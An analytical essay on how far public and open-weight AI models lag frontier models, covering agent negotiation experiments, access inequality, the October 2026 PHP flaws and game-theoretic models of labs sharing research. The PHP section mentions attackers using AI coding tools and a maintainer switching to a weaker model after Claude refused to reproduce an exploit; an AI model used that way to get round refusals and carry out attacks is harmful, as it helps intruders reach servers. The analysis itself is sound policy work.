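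Even with a perfect test, a lag in months says little about the difference in ability unless one also knows how fast models are improving. One common measure of ability is the length of the software tasks a model can complete, judged by how long a skilled person would need. Suppose this length doubles every d months. If a user's model is L months behind, the best model can handle tasks that are longer by a factor of

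2^(L/d).

If the length of the tasks models can do doubles every four months, it doubles twice during an eight-month lag, so the difference is fourfold. If it doubles every two months, the difference is sixteenfold. When the best model can do a job that would take a person 160 hours, the user's model can do a 40-hour job in the first case and only a 10-hour job in the second.

| Doubling time | Difference with a 3-month lag | Difference with an 8-month lag |
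|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.3-fold | 2.2-fold |
| 4 months | 1.7-fold | 4-fold |
| 2 months | 2.8-fold | 16-fold |

In August 2025, AI Frontiers cited a METR estimate that the length of tasks AI can complete was doubling roughly every seven months. If progress is faster now, the same lag between developers and the public means a larger difference in capability than it did then.

AISI found that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind closed models in hacking, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The gap in ability may not have narrowed, however, because AISI observed some of its largest jumps in closed models' hacking ability in April 2026. If ability doubled every 4 months in 2025 and every 2.75 months in 2026, the midpoint lags of 8 months and 5.5 months would both equal a fourfold difference in ability.

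An eight-month lag can mean a large difference in ability, according to CAISI's scores. CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together, much as examiners do with students and exam questions. On its scale, a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 14 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time.

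A backward-looking lag can also make an open-weight model seem closer to the leaders than it is. In June, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) matched GLM-5.2 to a closed model only 3.4 months older. Both scored about 51 on its index, but Fable 5 was already at 60, and nobody could know in June how long an open-weight model would take to reach that score. *How far behind are open models?* partly addresses this problem by dividing each benchmark into steps of five percentage points and measuring how long after closed models open ones reached each step. A long delay then counts in the average even if the model that ends it also reaches some scores that closed models had reached only recently.

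### What outsiders cannot see

Nathan Lambert expects the leading AI companies to offer their best models to programmers through APIs later than they do now, partly to save computing power and partly to prevent distillation. In *Open and closed models are on different exponentials* (Interconnects, 2026), he argues that they will be able to do this because people doing valuable work will always pay more for the best model, so the companies can earn high margins from their own products. He thinks open-weight developers will eventually stop trying to match the leaders' benchmark scores and instead make cheap models that businesses can adapt to particular tasks. He expects these changes to become clear over five to ten years.

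If Lambert is right about the delays, the usual measure of the open-weight lag will become misleading, because testers compare open-weight models with closed ones that are already public. If the leaders had held back every model for another three months, Raschka would have found a lag of about two days instead of 93, although Kimi K3.1 Pro would be no better. A Kimi user's lag behind Anthropic's own staff also includes the time that Anthropic had Fable 5.1 before releasing it. If that was two months, the user was about five months behind in early December.

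Developers have a competitive reason to keep such dates secret. METR had unusual access to Anthropic's information when it examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. But in the resulting report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could publish its broad conclusions about risk, but readers can't check them against the removed evidence.

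Many outsiders have tried to infer how advanced a model is from the computing power used to train it, but their guesses can be badly wrong. In December the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that people tended to overestimate the computing power used to train Anthropic's models. Most of those released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations, according to 机器之心.

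Both companies have started to disclose more. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who admitted that publishing the company's loss figures gives competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". He thought the need for shared safety measures was more important. However, Kaplan points out that pretraining loss leaves out the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so two models with the same loss could differ greatly in what they can do for a user.

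Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three other measures: how much AI research AI itself does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. If a growing share of computing power went to internal work, that would suggest customers were getting less of what the company has. But none of the three would show how much better the internal models are.

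To show whether the gap is growing, a developer would have to publish the date its staff began using each model and regularly report how its best internal and best public models score on the same tests. The tests must be hard enough that neither model gets nearly everything right. If the internal model led by 20 points in March and 40 in June, the gap in ability would have doubled even if the release lag had stayed at two months. A developer that didn't want rivals to see the scores could let an outside evaluator run the tests and publish only the difference. Anthropic already plans to have independent evaluators work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessors.

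## Does it matter to have a slightly weaker model?

Someone who relies on open-weight models is three to eight months behind the best models on sale. This gap matters little for uses that stay valuable when everyone has them, such as medical diagnosis. For those uses, guaranteeing everyone a high minimum level of access may be enough. The case for equal access rests mainly on competitive uses. For example, a person whose AI agent negotiates the price of a used car may pay more if the dealer's agent is better.

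### Where a good enough model will do

Once a model fills in nearly every benefit form correctly, a better one has little left to improve. Suppose last year's model gets two forms in a hundred wrong and the newest gets one wrong. Over a million forms, the older model gets 10,000 more wrong. That is a good reason to give the people who use it a better model, but its mistakes would harm them just as much if nobody had the newer one.

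In *Agentic Inequality*, Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2026) examine what happens when some people have better AI agents than others. They expect a "good-enough tier" to cover most basic uses wherever the gains from better models taper off. They also think publicly provided agents would help poorer households most, because those households face the most paperwork.

Many uses of AI are partly competitive. A student who learns chemistry from a chatbot knows more chemistry whatever her classmates use, but if thirty of them apply for one scholarship, she could lose it to a classmate with a better tutor. Similarly, other applicants' better models can reduce someone's chance of getting money from a limited grant fund, but not of getting a benefit that the law grants to everyone who qualifies. Some problems, such as a rare disease, may be too hard for the model everyone is guaranteed. A patient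 with such a disease needs a better model, but it doesn't have to be the same as everyone else's.

### How much a small edge is worth

Contests differ in how strongly they reward a small advantage. Economists often describe this with a formula associated with Gordon Tullock. If two sides have strengths x and y, the first side wins with probability

xʳ / (xʳ + yʳ),

where r measures how decisive a difference in strength is. A side that is 10 percent stronger wins 52 percent of the time if r is 1, 62 percent if r is 5, and 87 percent if r is 20. If both sides become twice as strong, their chances don't change. An equal upgrade for everybody therefore protects nobody's lead, but an upgrade for one side can hurt the other badly.

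In trading, a slightly better model can often decide who profits. The firm that first spots a mispriced share buys it, and a firm that spots it a second later may get nothing. A small advantage usually matters less in lawsuits, because the evidence limits what good argument can achieve. A tenant with a signed receipt should beat a landlord who says the rent never arrived, even if the landlord has a newer model. The model matters more when the evidence is evenly balanced, or when the document that would win the case is somewhere among 100,000 others.

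A side's strength also depends on things other than its AI model, such as money, data and experienced people. If the model accounts for a small part of a law firm's strength, a 10 percent better model makes the firm much less than 10 percent stronger. In bargaining, the weaker side normally still gets something, because it can walk away from a deal that would leave it worse off.

### Project Deal

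Bargaining is the contest researchers have tested most directly. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market the company ran for 69 employees in its San Francisco office in December 2025. Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy or sell and at what price. Each employee then got an agent with $100 to spend. The agents posted offers, haggled and closed deals in the company's chat software without checking with the employees.

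Anthropic ran four versions of this market in parallel. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's frontier model at the time. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead, and nobody knew that the models differed. Only one of the four markets was real, and all its agents used Opus. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then met to exchange the goods, which included a snowboard and 19 ping-pong balls.

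| Measure | Opus compared with Haiku |
|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | About 2 more |
| Chance of selling an item | 7 percentage points higher, but not statistically significant |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower |
| Fairness rating, where 4 is fair to both sides | 4.05, against 4.06 for Haiku |

The average item cost about $20, so having the weaker agent changed the price by 12 to 13 percent. In the real market, the average person sold 2.7 items and bought as many. With Haiku handling both their sales and their purchases, they would have lost about $14 and missed some deals entirely. In the most striking case, the same seller's broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

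The employees hardly noticed the difference between the models. Twenty-eight of them had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. After seeing the results of all four markets, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's, a split that could easily be chance. Anthropic worries that in real markets, "people on the losing end might not realize they're worse off". Another explanation is that the employees cared more about which things they ended up with than about a few dollars. But a shopper in an ordinary market would have even less chance of noticing, because they would see only one of the two prices.

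The experiment was small, and the participants were volunteers from one company trading with colleagues. One participant told Claude he wanted to seem "nice and not a haggler". All the agents came from one developer. The price differences cover only completed deals, so they overstate Opus's advantage in bargaining if it was also better at finding promising trades. Most importantly, the gap between a developer's best model and its smallest is much wider than "slightly weaker" suggests.

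Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference to prices or sales, which suggests that clever instructions may not make up for a weak model. But Anthropic cites a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra in which people's instructions did affect how well their agents performed.

### Haggling over cars and houses

*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on more expensive goods, though only in simulation. It used the retail prices of real electronic devices, vehicles and properties. The seller's agent also knew an estimated wholesale price, while the buyer's agent had a budget between 20 percent above retail and 20 percent below wholesale. Each of nine models played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself. They bargained over 50 products at five budget levels, for up to 30 rounds per negotiation.

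To measure how much a weaker agent costs a buyer, the researchers treated DeepSeek-R1 as strong, and GPT-3.5 and two small Qwen models as weak. When R1 represented both the buyer and the seller, the buyer got 6.1 percent off the retail price. Buyers with a weak agent paid 1 to 2 percent more than buyers with R1. On a $400,000 house, 2 percent is $8,000, enough to pay for 33 years of ChatGPT Plus.

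Weak sellers did worse, receiving 7 to 14 percent less than R1 did. These figures are for revenue, so profit can fall by a much larger percentage. If a product costs the seller $80 and would normally sell for $94, a price 7 percent lower cuts the profit nearly in half, and a price 14 percent lower leaves less than a dollar of profit. When agents negotiate, a small shop with a cheap agent may therefore be at more risk than its customers.

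Some of the losses came from basic mistakes. The smallest Qwen model in the main test agreed to pay more than its budget in about 12 percent of cases, compared with less than 2 percent for R1. Several buyers revealed their budgets when the seller asked, and then paid more than the retail price. A floor could prevent most of these mistakes, because an agent can obey a spending limit without being as capable as the seller's agent. GPT-4o-mini, also small and cheap, broke its budget least often of the nine models.

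No later study repeats this experiment exactly. The price gaps in Project Deal are consistent with it, but other tests show a weaker link between a model's general ability and its bargaining:

- *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) found no consistent relation between a model's size and its results, although larger Gemini models did better than smaller ones. Every model got worse deals when it had to buy from a monopolist.
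- In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), most models ignored which side had the stronger position, and GPT-4.1-nano, a very small model, got the highest possible selling price in four of six scenarios.
- Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, told agents what the other side wanted. The agents understood this information but didn't reliably get better deals with it, and the opening offers largely determined the result.

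A slightly better model didn't guarantee a better bargain in these tests. That could change quickly if newer models learn to exploit what they know about the other side, as a good human negotiator does. Two better agents could also leave both of their owners better off by agreeing sooner. In the simulated supply-chain deals of *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), agents reached agreement at least 98 percent of the time, but took about three rounds where perfectly rational bargainers would need one or two. Once the researchers subtracted the value lost to delay, only about two-thirds of the possible value was left.

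### More agents, and permission to use them

Two people with the same model can still be very unequal. Sharp and colleagues divide inequality in AI agents into three parts. Availability is whether a person can use an agent at all, given its price, the languages it handles and the skill it requires. Quality includes intelligence, but also speed, reliability, temperament and access to outside tools and databases. Quantity is how many agents a person can run, and someone with a thousand has something closer to a workforce than to a better tool.

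An attacker with a slightly weaker model can make up for some of the difference by making more attempts. Willison (2026) quotes results from an Anthropic test in which models tried to take control of programs by exploiting flaws in them. The open-weight GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4 percent of trials and Mythos Preview in 6 percent. If each attempt on a program had those odds, independently of the others, an attacker would need 57 attempts with GLM-5.3 for a 90 percent chance of at least one success, 50 percent more than the 38 needed with Mythos Preview.

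But GLM-5.2, the version before GLM-5.3, never succeeded in this test, and repeated attempts can't make up for a success rate of zero. A slightly weaker model can therefore be almost as good as the best one or useless, depending on whether it can do the task at all. The calculation also overstates how much repeated attempts help GLM-5.3, because the trials covered many different programs and some may be beyond it however often it tries. Sharp and colleagues also write that copies of the same agent tend to repeat one another's work, so the hundredth copy usually contributes much less than the second.

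People with more money can more easily buy extra use of a model than a better model. A landlord who can spend $10,000 on tokens for a lawsuit gets 500 times as much work from a model as a tenant who can spend $20 on the same one. Giving the tenant this month's model instead of last spring's would do little to close that gap.

An agent also needs permission to act. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* that since late 2025, the main limit on agents has been whether websites let them in. Amazon's terms of service restrict automated access, for example, and a manager at the social network X threatened to ban people who experimented with agents there. Pattison and colleagues think a standard is forming in a lawsuit between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity that would require an agent to have the website's permission as well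 as its user's.

Letting shops block shoppers' agents would favour sellers, since a shop never blocks its own agent. Pattison and colleagues propose that people who may use a service themselves should normally be free to send an agent instead, and that websites should restrict agents only to prevent a specific harm. They hope this would give ordinary people the sort of help that the wealthy now get from lawyers and brokers. Such a rule would help a shopper whose agent can't get into the shop more than a better model would.

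### Does AI narrow the gap between workers?

Controlled studies of AI at work give some support for guaranteeing everyone a minimum level of access. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, gave 1,174 adults a business problem to solve and randomly assigned some of them an AI assistant. The assistant helped everyone, and helped people with less education substantially more. Differences in underlying skills still affected how well participants did on a later task without AI, so the narrower gap depended on continued access to the assistant.

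*Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand and Idan, 2026) found a different kind of inequality, in how much people benefit from using a chatbot. Participants taught themselves a technical subject with either a chatbot or traditional materials. The chatbot improved performance on average, but some people gained a great deal while others gained nothing or did worse. Skill at getting useful answers from the model and checking them predicted who would benefit, while grades and prior knowledge did not. The results became less unequal when participants also received diagrams of how the subject's main concepts fit together.

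In a field experiment with small businesses in Kenya by Otis and others, owners who were already doing well gained about 15 percent from an AI adviser, while those who were struggling did about 8 percent worse. Business owners have to decide for themselves what to work on and which advice to follow. The same model that helps some of them may harm competitors who lack the judgement to reject bad advice.

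These experiments compare people who have AI with people who don't, or people who use it well with people who use it badly. None of them compares the newest model with one that is six months old, so they are evidence about the value of a minimum level of access rather than equal access. If two workers score 50 and 70 on a task without AI, and 70 and 80 with it, AI halves the gap between them from 20 points to 10. If the stronger worker then gets a newer model worth another 3 points, the gap grows to 13, which is still much smaller than before either had AI. But if only the worker with the higher score wins a contract, halving the gap does not help the other worker.

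Sharp and colleagues also doubt that the equalising effect will last. In the studies they review, AI helped employees with their own work, and the least experienced often improved the most. If agents carry out a whole process with little human help, a company can gain by running more of them, and how much they help a beginner no longer matters.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

In hacking, a few days can decide whether the attacker or the defender wins, so even a short delay in getting a model might matter. In October 2026 the maintainers of PHP, a programming language used by about 70 percent of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Either flaw could let an attacker run commands on a server without logging in.

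AI helped find the flaws. According to a timeline that Willison reproduces, the security company Wiz discovered the first one on August 19, using its own software together with models from Google and OpenAI. It had a working attack against WordPress two days later and reported its findings on August 24. PHP acknowledged the reports four weeks later, on September 21, and began working on a coordinated fix.

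The largest web hosts received the fix before the public, on the principle that defenders should go first. But on October 20 the flaws' reference numbers leaked, and one of the security firms that had reported the flaws accidentally published a video of its attack. PHP released the fix a day early, on October 21. At least one attacker already knew something about the flaws, since Amazon had recorded an attempt to use them four days before the release, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026).

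The expected wave of break-ins didn't come. *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reported that a day after the release, the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had worked. By October 26, a researcher had recorded 35 successful attacks on decoy servers he had set up to be easy targets. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* found no sign of widespread break-ins at that point.

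News of a smaller but serious attack came two days later. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) describes how a suspected Chinese group found about 19,000 firewalls exposed to the internet, narrowed them down to 240 and took full control of 25. Three of those were in a network affiliated with the US government. The security firm Dream observed the attack on October 25, four days after PHP released its fixes, so an organisation that normally installs updates once a month would have been too late.

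The attackers don't seem to have needed a secret model. Dream found Anthropic's Claude Code on their machines, along with a hacking tool set up to use models from DeepSeek and Kimi. Anyone can buy Claude Code, and both Chinese developers publish their models' weights. In *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, published in May, Schneier (2026) had already cited a test in which GPT-5.5, which was on general sale, matched the restricted Mythos. He also cited an analysis that found a smaller, cheaper model just as good if its user did more of the work. The attackers' expertise and the days defenders took to update probably mattered more here than a few months' difference between models.

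Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*, attributes much of the good result to the early distribution of fixes and some of it to luck, because the flaws were hard to exploit. Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asked in December whether the security industry had overreacted. The low number of break-ins doesn't show whether it had, since the rush to install fixes may have kept the number low. Many servers still lacked the fixes at the end of October.

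Defenders can lose time even when they have an excellent model. Willison recounts that Anil Madhavapeddy, who helps maintain the programming language OCaml, and his colleagues shared a security fix for discussion, and within about ten minutes somebody was probing his website for the flaw. When he tried to reproduce the attack, Claude Fable refused, so he switched to DeepSeek V4 Pro, an older and weaker model that would do it. People also have to read the reports these models produce. The maintainer of rclone, a program for copying files, received about 20 security reports in the project's first ten years and more than 40 in a single month of 2026. PHP is also getting more reports, with about as many contributors as before. Another paid maintainer might have shortened those four weeks in August and September more than a newer model would have.

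## Can rival developers or states keep an agreement to share?

A better model is most useful in competition, so the companies and governments that have one lose the most by sharing it. They might still share if their rivals did too. Each would give up its lead, but it could build on the others' discoveries and would no longer have to fear falling far behind. But each would do better still by using what the others share while keeping its own best work secret.

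An agreement between rival developers or states to share with each other would not by itself give the public more access to AI. If Anthropic and OpenAI showed each other every result, someone with a free account would have the same access as before. But one of the main reasons to keep a model from the public is to keep it from rivals, and a lasting agreement would weaken that reason.

### The sharing game

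Suppose two developers decide every year whether to share their advances with each other. The payoffs, in any unit of profit, are these:

| | Rival shares | Rival keeps its advances |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer shares** | 3 each | Developer 0, rival 5 |
| **Developer keeps its advances** | Developer 5, rival 0 | 2 each |

If they play only once, each side does better by keeping its advances. It gets 5 rather than 3 if the rival shares, and 2 rather than 0 if the rival doesn't. Both therefore keep their advances and get 2, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both shared. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies the term to the labs' choice about slowing down.

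Playing every year can change the result. Suppose each developer shares until the other breaks the agreement, and after that never shares again. Let w be the weight a developer gives to next year's payoff compared with this year's. Sharing for ever is worth 3 + 3w + 3w² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − w). A breach is worth 5 now and 2 in every later year, or 5 + 2w/(1 − w). Sharing is at least as good when

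3/(1 − w) ≥ 5 + 2w/(1 − w), which simplifies to w ≥ 2/3.

The weight a company gives to future profit depends on its patience and on how likely the arrangement is to last. A company might value next year's profit at 90 percent of this year's, but see a 20 percent chance that its rival's bankruptcy or a new law will end the arrangement by then. Its weight is then 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, barely enough for it to keep the agreement.

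This assumes that a cheat can always be punished. In AI, a year's secret lead might let a developer pull so far ahead that it no longer needs anything from its rival. Suppose a breach has a chance q of paying 5 for ever, and otherwise ends in the usual punishment. Sharing then lasts only if

w ≥ 2/(3(1 − q)).

| Chance that a breach wins for good | Smallest weight that sustains sharing |
|---|---|
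| 0 | 0.67 |
| 10% | 0.74 |
| 20% | 0.83 |
| 30% | 0.95 |
| One third or more | No weight below 1 is enough |

The company with a weight of 0.72 would cheat if the chance q were 10 percent. If q were one third, any company that cares even slightly more about this year than next would cheat. Nobody knows what q is for frontier AI, but it probably rises as models do more of the research, because a secret lead then grows faster.

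The threat also has to be believable. After a breach, both developers would earn more by forgiving it and starting again, and a developer that expects forgiveness has less to fear from breaking the agreement. If both knew which year would be the last, neither would share in that year, so neither would have a reason to share in the year before, and so on back to the start. Real developers don't know the date, but a company can see its own internal models and may realise before its rivals that the end is close.

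### Three labs in a race

Economists and philosophers have built more detailed models of AI races, most of them about safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) describes teams that can finish sooner by taking fewer precautions. In this model, disaster can become more likely when there are more teams or when teams know more about one another's abilities. For example, a team that knows it is slightly behind can see that cutting a few corners could put it in the lead.

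When a race is run only once, nobody can retaliate later. In the repeated sharing game, developers can punish a breach, but only if they know about it, so information also has a benefit. Openness about capabilities could therefore make a single race more dangerous but a long-running agreement more stable.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, looks directly at what happens when labs publish their research. Each of three labs chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. Faster research improves its chance of winning a commercial prize, but adds to the risk of a catastrophe that would destroy the value of all three. Delay gives safety research more time. A lab accepts another month of delay only if the month removes enough risk, and the amount it demands is its hurdle:

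hurdle = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain, and κ measures how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning the prize. With three labs, r at 0.25 percent, κ at 7.5 percent and π at one half, the hurdle is about 8.3 percent a month. If a common rule slowed all the labs together, the hurdle would be r, or 0.25 percent a month.

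Now suppose every lab publishes every finding about capabilities immediately. They all work from the same frontier, so no lab can get ahead and the κ term disappears. Each lab's research also moves every other lab forward, so each lab counts all of the danger it adds instead of a third, and Nr becomes r. The labs slow down as much as they would under the common rule, without anyone setting a limit on their speed.

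| Arrangement | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the dangerous period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| The prize no longer depends on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| One lab slows to 0.06% alone | 35% at the other two | – | 57% |

The dangerous period runs from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan took the 75 percent input from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and the model is fitted so that racing labs spend half their computing power on research. With an input of 25 percent, a common rule still reduces the risk to about 4 percent. The direction of the results is therefore more reliable than the numbers, but it also depends on assumptions. For instance, if the labs learned nothing from safety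 research, delay would only expose them to danger for longer.

A lab that holds back alone achieves 27 percent of what the common rule does, because its rivals slow down only a little. A developer that published everything while the others published nothing would be in a similar position to the player who gets 0 in the sharing game. Gan presents full publication as a benchmark and doesn't claim that developers would follow it without enforcement.

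Gan's result is about labs sharing research with one another, and it doesn't show that the public would get better access. A lab could publish all its methods and still charge any price for its model, and readers of the papers would need enormous numbers of chips to use them. The labs would also become equal partly by slowing down, finishing more than four years later than in the race. A patient waiting for a treatment that only the later models could find might prefer the race, but the labs' payoffs in Gan's model leave out what customers gain.

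In practice, publication would fall short of the ideal in three ways. Labs would publish late, and on Gan's figures even a three-month head start raises one lab's chance of the prize from 33.3 to 38.5 percent. Labs would also keep some research private. Foreign rivals would read whatever the labs published and would be free to publish nothing themselves.

Foreign rivals are the hardest problem for anyone who hopes that sharing among labs will lead to sharing with the public. Anything American labs publish openly is also available to their competitors, so a Chinese developer can combine it with its own secret work, and the race starts again between countries. The labs can keep foreign rivals out by sharing only among themselves and guarding the results, but that shuts out the public too.

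More rivals mean lower prices for users, but in Gan's model they also give each lab a stronger reason to race. The hurdle rises from 5.0 percent a month with two labs to 8.3 percent with three and 10.6 percent with four.

### States that trade knowledge for restraint

A leader may not agree to full sharing. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft hosted by GovAI, considers a smaller bargain between two states. The leader would share some of its knowledge, and the laggard would stop trying to build transformative AI, meaning AI that permanently changes the strategic situation.

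In one model of a race between two states, each state can pay for research in every period, which may produce a discovery or cause an accident that harms both. Both states benefit from knowledge they have in common, while only the leader benefits from what it alone knows. Nobody knows how many discoveries transformative AI will take. Under the bargain, the laggard stops its research, and the leader gives it one older discovery for each new one the leader makes, so the gap between them stays the same. If either state cheats, they race from then on.

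The leader can be certain that it will finish first. The laggard gets a growing stock of knowledge without paying for research, and both suffer fewer accidents because only one of them is experimenting.

Whether the two states keep the bargain depends on how many discoveries separate them. In one example, the laggard refuses when it is one discovery behind, because it has a good chance of overtaking the leader. When the gap is three or more, the leader refuses, since it will probably win anyway. Both prefer the deal only when the gap is two, which Stafford and Trager call the Goldilocks effect. It appears when the everyday benefits of AI are in a middle range and the prize for finishing first is large. When they made losing the final race less harmful in the same example, the leader refused at every gap, because it no longer feared a race enough to make concessions to avoid one.

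If the everyday benefits are too high, no gap works, because both states want to do their own research regardless. This may already be the case, since AI earns its developers a great deal even though nobody has built the transformative AI that the bargain is meant to control. The draft measures the gap in discoveries, while testers measure the lag of open-weight models in months, so its results don't show whether that lag is in the workable range.

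Paying the laggard to stay out of a race can fail where sharing knowledge with it works. As the leader gets further ahead, it has less to fear from a race and will pay less to prevent one. The laggard can foresee that the payments will eventually stop, so it would start racing before then. The leader can foresee this too, so the deal collapses before it begins. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to be a threat, which gives the leader a reason to keep the agreement. Stafford and Trager briefly mention that a leader could instead offer use of its technology through an API. That would probably have the same weakness as money, since the laggard wouldn't learn how to build the model.

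The bargain resembles the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The United States and the Soviet Union first drafted little more than a ban on spreading nuclear weapons. States without the weapons, some of which could have built a bomb within a decade, objected to a permanent division into haves and have-nots. They got an article that commits members to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge for peaceful uses. About 40 countries can build nuclear weapons, and nine have done so.

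American promises to defend allies, among other things, also held down the number of nuclear-armed states. Stafford and Trager cite the historian Swango, who denies that the Non-Proliferation Treaty was a trade of technology for restraint. They also cite studies which found that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek the bomb. The risk that sharing helps spread dangerous technology would be greater in AI, because useful and dangerous models require largely the same knowledge.

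Even if this bargain worked perfectly, it would give the laggard a minimum level of knowledge rather than parity with the leader. The laggard would keep learning but stay the same distance behind, and the leader would keep the last and most valuable discovery for itself.

### OpenAI's promise to assist a rival

OpenAI's 2018 Charter contains the best-known promise by a developer to give up a race. OpenAI worried that a race in the final stage of building artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, would leave no time for safety. It therefore committed to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. A typical trigger would be that project having a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

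In its Charter, OpenAI promised to help another project that shared its values if that project came close to building AGI first. The promise was unusual because it didn't depend on anyone doing the same in return. But OpenAI would decide whether a project met those conditions, and would work out the details case by case. In a close race, it could decline to help by saying it expected to finish first. The Charter names no outside judge and no penalty. The public wouldn't have received anything directly, since the help would go to another developer. In the same Charter, OpenAI predicted that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less of its research.

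OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* later repeated the promise and mentioned a second protection, a cap on shareholders' earnings meant to keep them from pushing the company to capture unlimited value. It also called for a global conversation about how to share access fairly. OpenAI has since restructured into a for-profit company. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the company dropped the word "safely" from its mission along the way. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) dates the largest cut to 2024, when OpenAI reduced several sentences to one about ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity.

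Altman did not mention stepping aside in the new OpenAI principles he published in April 2026. Desmarais (2026) concluded in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* that OpenAI would no longer step aside. That goes slightly too far, because OpenAI still had the Charter on its website in June. Altman also expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. But working together on a safety problem is a much smaller commitment than giving a competitor its staff and knowledge.

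The sharing game predicts this change. In 2018 OpenAI was a small non-profit laboratory with little revenue to lose. By 2026 it had investors, more than a billion users and a rival of about the same size, and it would have lost a large part of its business by keeping the promise.

### The White House Accord and the proposals to slow down

On September 29, 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the accord's four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models for dangerous abilities, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor to check it again, and have a board committee oversee all this.

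None of the four layers requires a company to share a model or a discovery with its rivals or the public. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) quotes the signatories' declaration that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely" and adds that they had already adopted several of the practices. The auditors' reports go to the company's own board. The companies did agree to meet regularly to set safety standards, which might lead them to exchange some safety research.

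The accord also has no penalty for breaking it. Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the matter as settled, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start". Gan applied the race model to the accord and found that audits might reduce the danger but wouldn't slow the labs, because each would gain as much from speed as before.

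A separate voluntary framework from August does involve sharing, but only with the government. It lets American officials review frontier models, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026).

Other people want the labs to slow down together. On July 28, employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI, which they said the world lacked. The letter, reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, describes every company and country as under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" down. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories that day, including Amodei. By the next afternoon there were more than 1,200, according to Nolan's *More than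 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026).

In September, in a letter on the New York State Assembly's website (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the labs to immediately establish a mutually agreed framework for pacing AI development. In November, Amodei outlined a federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The law would require risk assessments and outside testing, let the government block risky training, and make a developer wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to build the next one. On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing adequate safeguards.

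| Commitment or proposal | What developers would have to share | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter, 2018 | OpenAI's help, with a safer project close to AGI | None |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Nothing | None |
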